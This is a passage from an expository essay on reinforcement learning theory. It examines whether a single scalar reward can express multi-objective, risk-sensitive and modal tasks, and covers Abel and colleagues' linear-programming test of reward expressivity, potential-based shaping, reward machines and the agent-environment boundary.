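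The stock can be a list with one entry for each objective, so the designer can combine objectives in ways that a weighted sum can't. Vamplew and colleagues had objected that the designer can't give a reward for reaching a threshold until the episode ends, because the agent can reach the threshold and then fall below it again. With the stock in the state, the agent can gain reward as it approaches the threshold and lose that reward if it falls back.

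The delivery robot shows the limit of this approach. If the designer judges each delivery by its worse score, the balanced policy gets 4 every time and the coin toss gets 0, since each of its deliveries is either entirely unsafe or entirely slow. This rule assigns a utility to each run, so a single reward can express it once the state includes the running totals. If the designer instead averages speed and safety over all deliveries and then takes the worse average, the coin toss gets 5 and the balanced policy 4. No reward reproduces that ranking, however much memory the state includes, because the designer applies the rule to the averages rather than to each run.

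Ávila Pires and colleagues prove more generally that, even with the stock in the state, an objective reduces to a single reward only if it is the expected value of some function of the final total. With discounting, the function must also rank gambles the same way when every total is multiplied by the discount factor. Distance from a target of 0 meets this second requirement, but a standard risk-averse function such as x − αx² does not. They suspect that recording the past differently would remove the second requirement.

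### The best policy or the whole ranking

The variance penalty is not the expected value of any function of the total, so the theorem applies to it. Bowling and colleagues attribute the trouble in their two-step example to their fifth axiom, the one about time, and say that adding to the state overcomes it. They are right about the best policy, because if the state includes the first reward, the designer can give the agent a reward of 1 for choosing its opposite.

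That doesn't rank the other policies correctly. Let k be 4, so that always taking the 1 scores 0.5 and taking the opposite scores 1. Consider an agent that takes the 1 after a first reward of 0, and takes it 75% of the time after a first reward of 1. Its total is 2 with probability 0.375 and otherwise 1. The mean is 1.375 and the variance is about 0.234, so the score is 1.375 − 4 × 0.234, or about 0.44. This agent only mixes the other two policies, so under any reward its expected return must lie between theirs, but its score is lower than both.

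The underlying problem is again a violation of independence. With k at 4, a guaranteed total of 2 scores 2 and a guaranteed total of 1 scores 1, so 2 is preferred. But if there is already a 50% chance that the total will be 1, making the total 2 otherwise gives a score of 0.5, while making it 1 gives a score of 1. The preference therefore reverses, however much memory the agent has.

A designer who wants the total to be as close to 1 as possible doesn't have this problem. The stock can start at −1, and f can be minus the square of the stock. The best policy is again to take the opposite of what came first, but this time the reward also ranks every other policy correctly. The two goals therefore have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently.

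The same distinction applies to a common measure of risk in finance, the average return in the worst 10% (or some other share) of cases. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that, for a suitable starting stock, maximising an ordinary expected utility yields a policy that is best by this measure. But the measure isn't an expected utility, so no reward reproduces its whole ranking.

They also show that an agent can sometimes pursue an objective without any equivalent reward. Their planning method works with the full distribution of returns instead of only its mean. In tasks of fixed length without discounting, it can handle the rule that any chance of a negative total is unacceptable, and that all such chances are equally bad. Since a 1% chance is no better than a 99% chance, this rule has no expected utility behind it. (It also seems a poor rule for anyone who can't get the chance down to zero.)

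A single reward whose optimal policy is the best policy for the task would be enough if training reliably found that policy. Skalse and Abate are right that it often doesn't. For tasks that a single reward can capture only in this sense, an agent partway through training may increase its return while getting worse at the task.

### Drives as minimum requirements

Vamplew and colleagues look to biology for evidence that intelligence needs several rewards. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals pursue food, water, sex and company, and don't treat these as interchangeable. An animal must respond to pain at once, but can put off responding to hunger for hours or days. A region at the front of the human brain does appear to represent different rewards on a common scale, but their relative values change, with food valued more highly when a person is hungry.

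A single reward can handle a changing exchange rate if the state includes hunger. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, by Hamidi and Deacon, accepts this, and also that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, but argues that drives are minimum requirements to be met. Temperature, acidity and salt all have lethal limits, so an animal needs to keep each of them within bounds and gains nothing by maximising any of them. Hamidi and Deacon compare an animal that gathers food while keeping risk within a survival budget to a constrained Markov decision process, and conclude from the work of Bowling and colleagues that such goals can violate independence. For example, the best policy might be to forage with probability one half, which no single reward can make uniquely best.

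The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The constraint that breaks independence limits an average, whereas a lethal limit applies to what happens to a particular animal. Having had a chance of staying warm doesn't help an animal that freezes to death. If surviving has a utility of 1 and dying 0, the goal is to maximise the probability of survival, which satisfies independence.

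A single reward can also represent a requirement that stops mattering once the agent has met it. Ávila Pires and colleagues treat each drive as an entry in the stock and count only the shortfalls. If an animal needs five units of food, its stock for food starts at −5. Each of the first five units earns a reward of 1, and any further food earns 0. They point out that the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had designed a reward for reducing drives that has the same construction.

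Hamidi and Deacon also cite experiments in which individual dopamine neurons responded to errors about particular features instead of all sending the same signal. These results are evidence about how brains learn and may be a good reason to build artificial agents with several signals, but they don't settle whether one number could rank the animal's possible lives.

### Tasks about what remains possible

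A different kind of task concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. Their example is requiring that the agent always be able to return to where it started. The agent must avoid places it couldn't return from, even if it never actually goes back.

A modal reward depends on the state, the action and the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. In any one environment, the designer can turn it into an ordinary reward by filling in that environment's transition function. But if the dependence on the transition function makes a real difference, no ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in every environment.

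The proof follows almost directly from the definition, as an example shows. A robot can walk through a door into a storeroom. In one building the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. The robot's observations on the way in are the same in both. The instruction forbids going through the second door but not the first, whereas an ordinary reward has to give the same number for that step in both buildings.

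This objection differs from the ones about risk and averages. If the robot walks into the storeroom and stays there, the same things happen in both buildings, so Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal requires the two histories to be equally good. The instruction therefore does not fit that definition, regardless of the axioms.

Adding to the state can help here too. If the robot can see whether the lock has engaged, the two histories differ, and an ordinary reward can penalise the lock. But somebody has to know which features of a building could trap a robot. Skalse and Abate object that a designer might have to list every state from which the robot can get back, even though a major purpose of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that nobody has mapped.

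Such instructions are useful when the designer doesn't fully trust the training environment. If a simulation underestimates how easily a robot slips, a robot that has learned only to stay off the stairs may still walk along the top step. One that has learned to avoid any place from which it could quickly fall has some margin for error.

Skalse and Abate sketch a way to learn these tasks, though they haven't implemented it. The agent would learn to do its main job and, at the same time, to get back to the start, earning a separate reward of 1 when it arrived. The value it learned for getting back would be close to 0 wherever the start was out of reach. The agent would use that value to scale its reward for the main job, so that it earned nothing in places it couldn't leave. It would still maximise a single number at each step, but it would have to work out part of that number from what it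 had learned about the building.

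## The view that the task comes first and reward only communicates it

People can follow the instruction never to enter a room they couldn't leave, even though no ordinary reward expresses it in every building. This suggests that a task is distinct from the reward for it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) develop this idea in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* with two characters. Alice, the designer, has a task in mind for Bob, a learner who maximises whatever reward he receives. Alice may think about the task in any terms she likes and may know far more about the environment than Bob can observe, but she has to turn the task into numerical rewards before he can learn it.

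Abel and colleagues distinguish what a task is from what signal can convey it to a learner, and they treat reward only as such a signal. One can then ask which tasks reward can convey, a question that would be trivial if a task were by definition whatever maximises some reward.

### Three accounts of a task

Naming the best policy doesn't fully describe what Alice wants. In a well-known textbook example, a small grid has a goal in one square and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best policy, but it doesn't specify that standing still is better than walking into the fire. Abel and colleagues therefore let Alice describe her task in one of three ways.

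| Account of the task | What Alice specifies | What the reward has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable policies | Which policies are good enough | Give each of them a higher expected return than any other policy |
| Ordering of policies | Which policies are better than, worse than or equal to which others | Put their expected returns in the same order |
| Ordering of trajectories | The same, for runs of a fixed length | Put the returns of the runs in the same order |

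An ordering of trajectories can capture how the agent reaches a goal as well as whether it does. For example, Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps or, failing that, to get to a halfway point in under 20 steps. She may leave some pairs of trajectories unranked, and the reward can then rank them either way.

A reward can express a set of acceptable policies by a strict standard, under which they must all earn the same amount and more than any other policy, or by a looser one, under which they only have to earn more than the others. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms, presses a red or a blue button in each, and has to press red at least once. A reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue meets the looser standard, because only blue-blue earns nothing. No reward meets the strict one. If red-red ties with red-blue, the colour makes no difference to the reward in the second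 room, and if red-red ties with blue-red, it makes no difference in the first. Blue-blue then earns as much as the acceptable policies.

### Tasks without a Markov reward

Under each account, Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward expresses. The blog post *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021), which summarises the paper, gives a clear example. A robot stands on a path that loops around a block, and Alice wants it to go all the way round, in either direction. Both directions take it through every square, so if both policies are optimal, moving either way must be optimal in every square. A robot that steps back and forth between two squares forever is then also making an optimal move every time, so its return is just as high.

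The paper's example is the task "always move in the same direction" on an open grid. If the robot can start anywhere, always going right is optimal only if right is a best move in every square, and the same is true of left, up and down. A reward that makes all four behaviours optimal therefore makes all four moves equally good everywhere, so a robot that zigzags does as well as one that never turns.

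The example is weaker if the robot always starts in the same square in the middle of the grid and never slips. Its position then shows which way it has been heading, so Alice could reward it for continuing in that direction. The task still counts as inexpressible, but only because a policy specifies a move for every square, including those the robot never reaches. A policy of going up in the starting column and left everywhere else isn't on Alice's list, but it earns exactly as much as always going up, and Alice has no obvious reason to mind that.

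The loop and the earlier task of doing each of two actions once are more serious cases. Abel and colleagues show that the two-action task cannot be expressed, whatever the discount factor or transition probabilities.

### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Alice can use Abel and colleagues' method to find out whether her task has a suitable reward. The method uses linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming applies because a policy's expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by discounted counts of its actions, as in Skalse and Abate's proof.

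Take the two rooms again, with γ at 0.5, and suppose Alice accepts only red in the first room followed by blue in the second. The unknowns are the four rewards r₁, b₁, r₂ and b₂, which we can keep between 0 and 1. The method starts by listing the policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state, which Abel and colleagues call the fringe. Here they are blue-blue and red-red. The acceptable policy has to beat each of them by at least some margin ε:

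r₁ + 0.5b₂ ≥ b₁ + 0.5b₂ + ε

r₁ + 0.5b₂ ≥ r₁ + 0.5r₂ + ε

The program then maximises ε over the possible rewards. The maximum is 0.5, reached for instance when r₁ and b₂ are 1 and the other two are 0. Since ε is positive, these rewards express the task.

Suppose Alice also accepts blue followed by red. The strict standard then also requires that r₁ + 0.5b₂ = b₁ + 0.5r₂. The returns of the two acceptable policies always have the same total as those of red-red and blue-blue, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the other two. The largest possible ε is therefore 0, and the program outputs that no reward exists.

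In the first version of the task, the program never compared red-blue with blue-red. It didn't need to, because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time without ever making it worse. A series of such changes that starts outside the acceptable set has to enter it from the fringe. If every fringe policy is worse than the acceptable ones, so is every policy further out. This greatly reduces the number of policies to compare. With 20 states and 4 actions there are about a trillion policies, but each has only 60 neighbours.

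The same argument shows why the loop fails even under the looser standard. Improving an acceptable policy one state at a time must never lead outside the set, so acceptable policies have to be linked by changes to the action in a single state. The clockwise and anticlockwise policies are not linked in this way, because they differ in every square.

The method can also look for one reward that works in several environments. It runs in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. However, that size includes Alice's list of policies, which may be enormous, and she needs to know the probability of every transition. She must also be free to use any number as a reward. If every reward has to be 0 or 1, deciding whether any such reward fits a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

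### Two experiments

Abel and colleagues then measured how often a reward exists. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the program on each. The environments were tiny, usually with four states and three actions, and most sets contained two policies. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no reward. The share of tasks with a reward fell as the sets grew and as the policies within a set became less alike. It was higher under the looser standard.

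This shows that the failures aren't confined to specially built examples, but it is weak evidence of how often designers would encounter them, because people don't choose their tasks at random. Two policies drawn at random usually differ in several states, and if the agent can reach every state, no reward can single out such a pair. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

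The second experiment used the grid with the fire, and each move had a probability of 0.35 of slipping sideways. Alice accepted two extremely cautious policies, in which a robot next to the fire steers in a safe direction and relies on a slip to make progress. Bob used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and updates it after every step. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, he quickly learned an acceptable policy from the reward that the program had produced. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire makes slightly different behaviour optimal, so with it he learned a policy that was close to Alice's but not the same.

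Neither reward is better in itself, since they convey different tasks. The speed isn't surprising, because the program computed its reward from policies that Alice already knew were good.

### Stating the task and guiding the learner

Reward both specifies the task and gives the learner feedback as it learns to do it. Abel and colleagues set the second role aside, but a designer often can't. A reward of 1 at a distant goal and 0 everywhere else specifies the task perfectly, but a robot may wander for a very long time before it receives any reward. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping.

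Shaping can change the task by accident. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a simple numerical example. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the cyclist can get more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

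Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the cyclist's case, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, so a step forward still adds 3 to the reward but a step back now subtracts 3. With the original reward of −1 per step included, going forward and back earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the designer added anything.

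With discounting, the added terms over three steps are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so only the first and last terms remain. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so neither does the first term, −Φ(s₀). As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out, the last term tends to 0 in an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If episodes end, the designer can make the last term 0 by giving every final state a potential of 0. Either way, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

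The bonuses around a loop can still be nonzero. With γ at 0.9 and a potential of −10 everywhere, every step earns a bonus of 1. But every policy collects those bonuses, and they always add up to 10 after discounting. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same reasoning to correct the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change other than potential-based shaping or multiplying the reward by a positive constant may make a bad policy optimal in some environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that potential-based shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, not only the best one, because it shifts all returns together. Shaping therefore meets even Skalse and Abate's stricter standard for expressing a task.

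The robot that learned to walk through crowds had a reward of almost this form, 0.5 for each metre of progress, but its designers left out the factor γ, which was 0.99. Compared with proper shaping, the omission adds a penalty of 0.005 per step for each metre still to go, so the bonus slightly changed the task in favour of getting close early.

A good potential is a rough guess at the value of each state. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, a robot crossed a grid on which its moves succeeded 80% of the time, and the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. This and similar potentials cut learning time substantially. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner without shaping makes the same updates if the potentials are added to its initial value estimates. So this kind of shaping works like a change to the learner's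 starting estimates and doesn't change the task.

### Rewards for limited agents

Sometimes a designer does better by giving the agent a reward that differs from the goal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated an animal on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness went up by 1 for every step it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. They tried 3,240 rewards, let the animal learn from each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, and compared the resulting fitness.

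The best reward differed from fitness, giving −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty. Every reward that beat the best one based on hunger alone penalised thirst, and a penalty of about 0.04 worked best. If the reward made relief from thirst too valuable, the animal drank when it should have been eating. An animal rewarded only for eating could in principle have learned that it needed to drink, but with the penalty for thirst, animals didn't have to learn this afresh in each lifetime.

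In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis tied the effect to the agent's limitations. Their simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. When it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't see a worm until reaching it, and it doesn't remember where it has already looked.

| Agent | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|
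| Rewarded only for worms | About 116,000 |
| Moving at random | 167 |
| Rewarded for worms and for moves it hasn't made recently | 13 |
| Able to keep track of where the worm could be | 9 |

The designer wanted the bird to eat worms, but a bird rewarded only for eating them did far worse than chance. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on making neglected moves as on eating. In a version where the bird could see the worm, the extra reward stopped helping once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, the furthest it ever needed to plan. Sorg and colleagues therefore conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

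These results support separating Alice's task from Bob's reward, because the right reward depends on what Bob can see, remember and plan. They are not evidence against the reward hypothesis, since the designer's goal in both studies was already a numerical total, either of steps without hunger or of worms eaten.

### Logic, machines and programs

If reward is one way of communicating a task, there may be others that are easier to write. In an example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. Its position alone can't determine the reward, which also depends on whether it has the coffee. The robot earns a reward of 1 if it steps left to the coffee machine, steps back and goes down two squares to the office. If it goes straight down instead, the same last step earns 0.

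Linear temporal logic states such tasks as formulas about what happens over time. With F for "at some point from now on", G for "at every step" and ¬ for "not", the coffee task is

F(coffee and F office) and G(¬ broken decoration)

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) represent the same task as a small machine that tracks which stage the robot has reached. In the simplest kind, each event moves the machine to a new state and produces a reward.

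| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |

Larger reward machines can describe longer tasks. In one from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025), the robot must patrol four places, collect the mail and a coffee in either order, and then go to the office. But a reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't count without limit. It could check that the robot delivers three coffees, but not that the robot delivers one for each person who joined a queue of any length. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines with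 a richer language that supports counting and memory.

People can set themselves odd goals. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space in a supermarket's car park. A program could keep a list of the spaces he had used and give him a point for each new one. To study such goals, the researchers asked people to invent single-player games in a virtual bedroom full of toys, then translated the resulting 98 games by hand into programs that describe what the player has to do and how to score it. In one game, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

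The programs shared many parts. Five common structures, such as holding an object, accounted for almost half of all the parts in use, while half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. A list of rewards for every state and action wouldn't show that two ball games differ only in where the ball has to land. Davidson and colleagues also had a computer model recombine the parts into new games. Where these resembled the kinds people had made, a separate group of 100 raters scored them about the same as the real ones. (The translation probably lost some of what the players meant, as Davidson and colleagues admit.)

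### The form and meaning of goals

Abel and Ho compare all these notations to languages. A sentence has a form, which is its words and their order, and a meaning. Similarly, a reward is part of the form of a goal, and the goal's meaning is a preference between policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Alice can multiply every reward by 10 without changing the preferences, much as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by the dog" describe the same event.

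Potential-based shaping also changes the reward without changing the task it communicates. In Abel and Ho's example, a runner wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, takes pleasure in beating the previous day's time. The runner must dislike slowing down as much as they enjoy speeding up. Otherwise, the best plan is to slow down and improve again repeatedly.

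Goals with the same meaning may still differ in usefulness. Cooking at home more is much the same goal as eating out less, but it is easier to plan for because one can start with a single dish. Markov rewards are popular partly because they suit dynamic programming. Temporal logic can express more about the order of events, and its formulas combine easily. Combining behaviours is riskier than combining goals. If a rat knows one route to a large cheese that passes a blue cheese and another that passes a pink one, averaging the two routes may take it straight to the large cheese and miss both of the others.

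Abel and Ho say that any account of goals will come down to preferences of some kind. They were more cautious in the earlier *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, written with Anna Harutyunyan, where they called preferences "just another language for characterizing goals" and expected there to be other such languages. That caution seems right, because the instruction about rooms one can't leave concerns what could happen, and a preference between the things that do happen doesn't capture it.

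### The reply that it all becomes reward anyway

A defender of the reward hypothesis can argue that logic and programs are convenient ways to write a reward, as programming languages are convenient ways to write machine code, and that Bob still maximises an expected total. According to *Do It for HER* (2026), the widely adopted way to train an agent on a temporal-logic task is to convert the formula into a finite automaton, a machine much like the one for coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a reward machine is equivalent to an ordinary Markov reward once the agent's state includes the machine's state, which serves the same purpose as the patient's ticked chart.

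The same device also works for the loop. If the state includes the direction of the last move, Alice can give 1 for every move that continues in that direction, and a robot that steps back and forth earns nothing. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that they were asking about a fixed environment, whose states somebody has already chosen, and that a reward based on history raises the question of whether the states must change too.

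The strength of this answer depends on what determines the states. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that in people and animals the goal does. Someone walking to the park can treat all routes as the same until they also want a coffee, and then the routes that pass a café become a separate category. If Alice can likewise choose the states to suit her task, the failure on the loop is a reason to add the direction of travel to them, and no longer much of an objection to reward.

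Translating a task into reward can still lose useful information. An agent that receives only the rewards has to learn that the coffee task has two stages. An agent with access to the machine has that information from the start. It can also work out what reward any step would have earned at the other stage, so it can use a walk down the corridor without coffee to learn about the same walk with coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that agents with this access learned faster and often learned better policies. These agents were still maximising reward, but they had more information about the task than the reward alone conveys.

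## How much of the task does the environment define?

The reward Alice writes means little until Bob has an environment to earn it in. Suppose Bob plays rock, paper, scissors and gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. One opponent always plays rock, and another always plays the move that would have beaten Bob's previous one. Excluding the first round, Bob's average reward per round is as follows.

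| Bob's policy | Against constant rock | Against the opponent who reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 1 | −1 |
| Paper, rock, scissors, and repeat | 0 | 1 |

The rules, actions and rewards are the same in both columns. Only the other player differs, and that change makes a policy that won every round lose every round.

### Where the agent ends

The agent is only the part that makes decisions, so its body belongs to the environment. In Silver and colleagues' squirrel example, the agent is the squirrel's brain, which receives sensations from the body and sends it motor commands. The environment includes the squirrel's muscles, the wind and the branch that a nut rests on, as well as ageing, disease and injury. Under this definition, a squirrel with a broken leg is the same agent in a harder environment.

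The environment also includes opponents, users and the source of the reward. Silver and colleagues call the environment the problem and the agent the solution, so choosing the boundary between them means deciding what to take as given.

### Moving the line

Programs that learn to play Atari games commonly shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that the shrinking can be counted as part of either the environment or the agent. The program runs the same way in both cases, but the optimal values (the expected returns under the best policy) generally differ.

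For example, suppose a robot packs fruit from a belt on which half the fruit is ripe. It receives a reward of 1 for boxing a ripe fruit, 0 for boxing an unripe one, and 0.6 for sending any fruit to be juiced. The robot's camera images show which fruit is ripe, but a program then compresses them so heavily that all the fruit looks alike.

If the compression belongs to the environment, all fruit looks the same to the agent. Boxing earns an average reward of 0.5 and juicing earns 0.6, so the best policy is to juice everything. If the compression belongs to the agent, the agent receives the full picture, and the best policy is to box the ripe fruit and juice the rest, for an average of 0.8. The same robot, juicing everything, is therefore optimal under the first description and 0.2 short of optimal under the second.

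Jiang's own example has only one action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in another, each equally likely. The learner predicts 0.5 for both. If the two situations look identical to the agent, that prediction is exactly right. If they count as different, it is wrong by 0.5 each time, and a standard type of performance guarantee penalises the error. The guaranteed reward falls from 0.5 to

0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5

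even though a learner with one action will average 0.5 whatever happens. Jiang's remedy is a form of analysis that gives the same guarantee wherever one draws the line. Many existing algorithms already behave the same way under every choice, so the problem lies mainly in the theory about them.

It matters less which side of the agent-environment line a processing step falls on when the step loses no information. In *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (2025), an agent steers one spacecraft near another. The usual equations measure its position from the other craft, and the researchers convert the observations so that the agent's own craft is at the origin. This change is reversible, so the best achievable return is the same whether the agent or the environment makes it. It could still make learning easier or harder, which the experiment is designed to measure.

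### Is the boundary only a point of view?

If the line between agent and environment can move while the machine stays the same, it may seem to exist only for the observer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, and also argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on a frame of reference, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand. They start from a definition of agency with four conditions and argue that each requires such a choice.

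| Condition for agency | Example | What the observer has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| It has a boundary | A person holding a stick | Whether the stick is part of the person |
| It is the source of its own actions | A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over | Which causes to include in the description |
| It has a goal | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° | What makes a goal meaningful |
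| It adapts | A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs | Which changes in output count as adapting |

The condition about goals bears most directly on reward. An observer can describe the broken thermostat as wanting the room at 20°, or a rock as wanting to roll downhill, and behaviour alone can't rule these descriptions out. For example, a reward of 0 at every step fits anything a system might do, because it makes every policy optimal. To say what a system is pursuing, the observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

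Abel, Barreto and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. The argument is persuasive about rocks and thermostats, but they also call the choices "arbitrary", which seems too strong for a system that somebody is building. A firm has a good reason to count the packing robot's compression software as part of the agent if it can rewrite that software, and a good reason not to if it bought a sealed camera. Once the firm has drawn the line, finding the best policy is a mathematical problem. They do mention one way to choose, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is to use whichever description is most useful for predicting or explaining the system.

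*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. Q-learning, for example, is one method that an agent might use, and doesn't describe agents in general. The paper therefore lists the boundary between agent and environment among the topics that the field still needs better concepts to study.

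### Which differences matter

Silver and colleagues list eleven ways environments can vary. Some of them, such as whether actions are separate options or points on a continuous scale, mainly affect the choice of algorithm. Others change which abilities the agent needs, as in their example of a kitchen robot.

| Dimension | Easier kitchen | Harder kitchen | What the harder kitchen demands |
|---|---|---|---|
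| Observability | The robot can see into every cupboard | It sees only what is in front of it | Memory |
| Chance | Plates stay where the robot puts them | Plates sometimes slip | Plans that leave a margin for error |
| Other agents | Nobody else is there | A family is cooking | Predicting what people will do |
| Change over time | The layout is fixed | The family keeps rearranging things | Continued learning |
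| Timing | Everything waits for the robot | Pans boil over while it decides | Quick decisions |
| Reality | A simulation | A real house | Care, since no one can undo a breakage |

The basic loop gives the agent as long as it likes to choose an action, so timing is easy to overlook. Silver and colleagues point out that a lion will attack while its prey is still deciding whether to run. Suppose the robot can respond to a spill with a careful plan, which takes five seconds to work out and yields a reward of 10, or a rough one, which takes one second and yields 8. In a simulator that pauses while the robot computes, the careful plan is better. If the spill spreads and the reward falls by 1 for every second of delay, the careful plan yields 5 and the rough one 7.

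If the environment changes over time, that affects what counts as success. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* criticises researchers' tendency to treat learning as a search that ends when the agent has found a solution. That approach suits backgammon, whose rules never change. But in a house where people move the plates, a robot that stops learning once it has a good policy will gradually get worse, so its designer should care more about how well it keeps adapting than about its policy on any particular day.

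### One task in two buildings

Alice may not know which environment Bob will end up in. This can matter because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, as Abel and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper on Markov reward.

Their proof uses two environments in which the same actions have opposite effects. One can picture each environment as a building with two rooms and a green and a red button in each room. In the first building, green keeps the robot where it is and red moves it to the other room. In the second, the buttons' effects are swapped. The robot starts in either room with equal probability, and Alice wants it to press green in room 1 and red in room 2.

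In the first building, a robot that does this ends up in room 1 and stays there. In the second, it ends up in room 2 and stays there. Suppose the reward is 1 for each step that begins in room 1 and 0 for each step that begins in room 2, with γ at 0.9. The expected returns are then:

| Policy | First building | Second building |
|---|---|---|
| Green in room 1, red in room 2 (Alice's choice) | 9.5 | 0.5 |
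| Red in room 1, green in room 2 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Always green | 5 | 5 |
| Always red | 5 | 5 |

This reward expresses the task in the first building, but in the second it makes Alice's policy the worst of the four. Giving the 1 to room 2 instead has the opposite result. If both rooms give the same reward, all four policies tie. So no reward that depends only on the room can express the task in both buildings.

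The proof covers only rewards of that kind. If Alice can reward actions as well, 1 for each correct button works everywhere, although she has to know the correct buttons in advance. Abel and colleagues suspect that rewards for actions can run into the same trouble, and one can build a case with a ranking of policies. A robot starts in one of two rooms and presses red or blue once. Alice thinks that pressing red in both rooms is the best policy and pressing blue in both is the worst. The two policies that press red in only one room come in between, and she regards them as equally good. If the robot is equally likely to start in either room, red must beat blue by the same amount in both. If it starts in room 1 80% of the time, red must beat blue by four times as much in room 2. No reward can do both. (If Alice gave up the exact tie, 1 for red and 0 for blue would be good enough in both cases.)

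How much this matters depends on Alice's task. It would be strange for her to want the same button presses in two buildings where they do opposite things. If she only cares which room the robot ends up in, one reward works for both buildings, and the robot will learn different presses in each. Bowling and colleagues likewise define all goals in terms of what happens.

### From the simulator to the world

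Designers who work in simulators can easily confuse the two kinds of task. Take the earlier choice between a short path of 4 steps, with some risk of a crash at the end, and a safe path of 8 steps, where each step costs 1. A designer who wants the robot to take the safe path might raise the crash penalty until the simulated robot does so. If the simulator gives the short path a 10% chance of a crash, a penalty of 50 is enough:

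short path: −4 − 0.1 × 50 = −9

safe path: −8

In the real building, the chance of a crash is 5%. The short path now has an expected return of −6.5, so a robot that keeps learning in the building will switch to it. If a crash is as bad as 50 steps of delay, the robot is right to switch. But if the designer settled on 50 only because it gave the right behaviour in the simulator, the reward no longer matches what the designer wants. A robot that stopped learning before it left the simulator would stay on the safe path in either case, since it no longer uses the reward to choose.

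Alice can partly protect herself by writing down several versions of the environment, with different crash probabilities, and using the linear program to look for one reward that works in all of them. This helps only if one of her versions is close to the truth. Many tasks have a reward that works across a wide range of environments. Abel and colleagues conclude that she must know "precisely" which environment Bob will inhabit, but their theorem shows only that this is sometimes true.

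Alice could also let Bob see which environment he is in. The theorem assumes that both buildings share the same states. If a sign on the wall shows which building he is in, room 1 of the first and room 1 of the second become different states, and she can give them different rewards.

### Environments for language models

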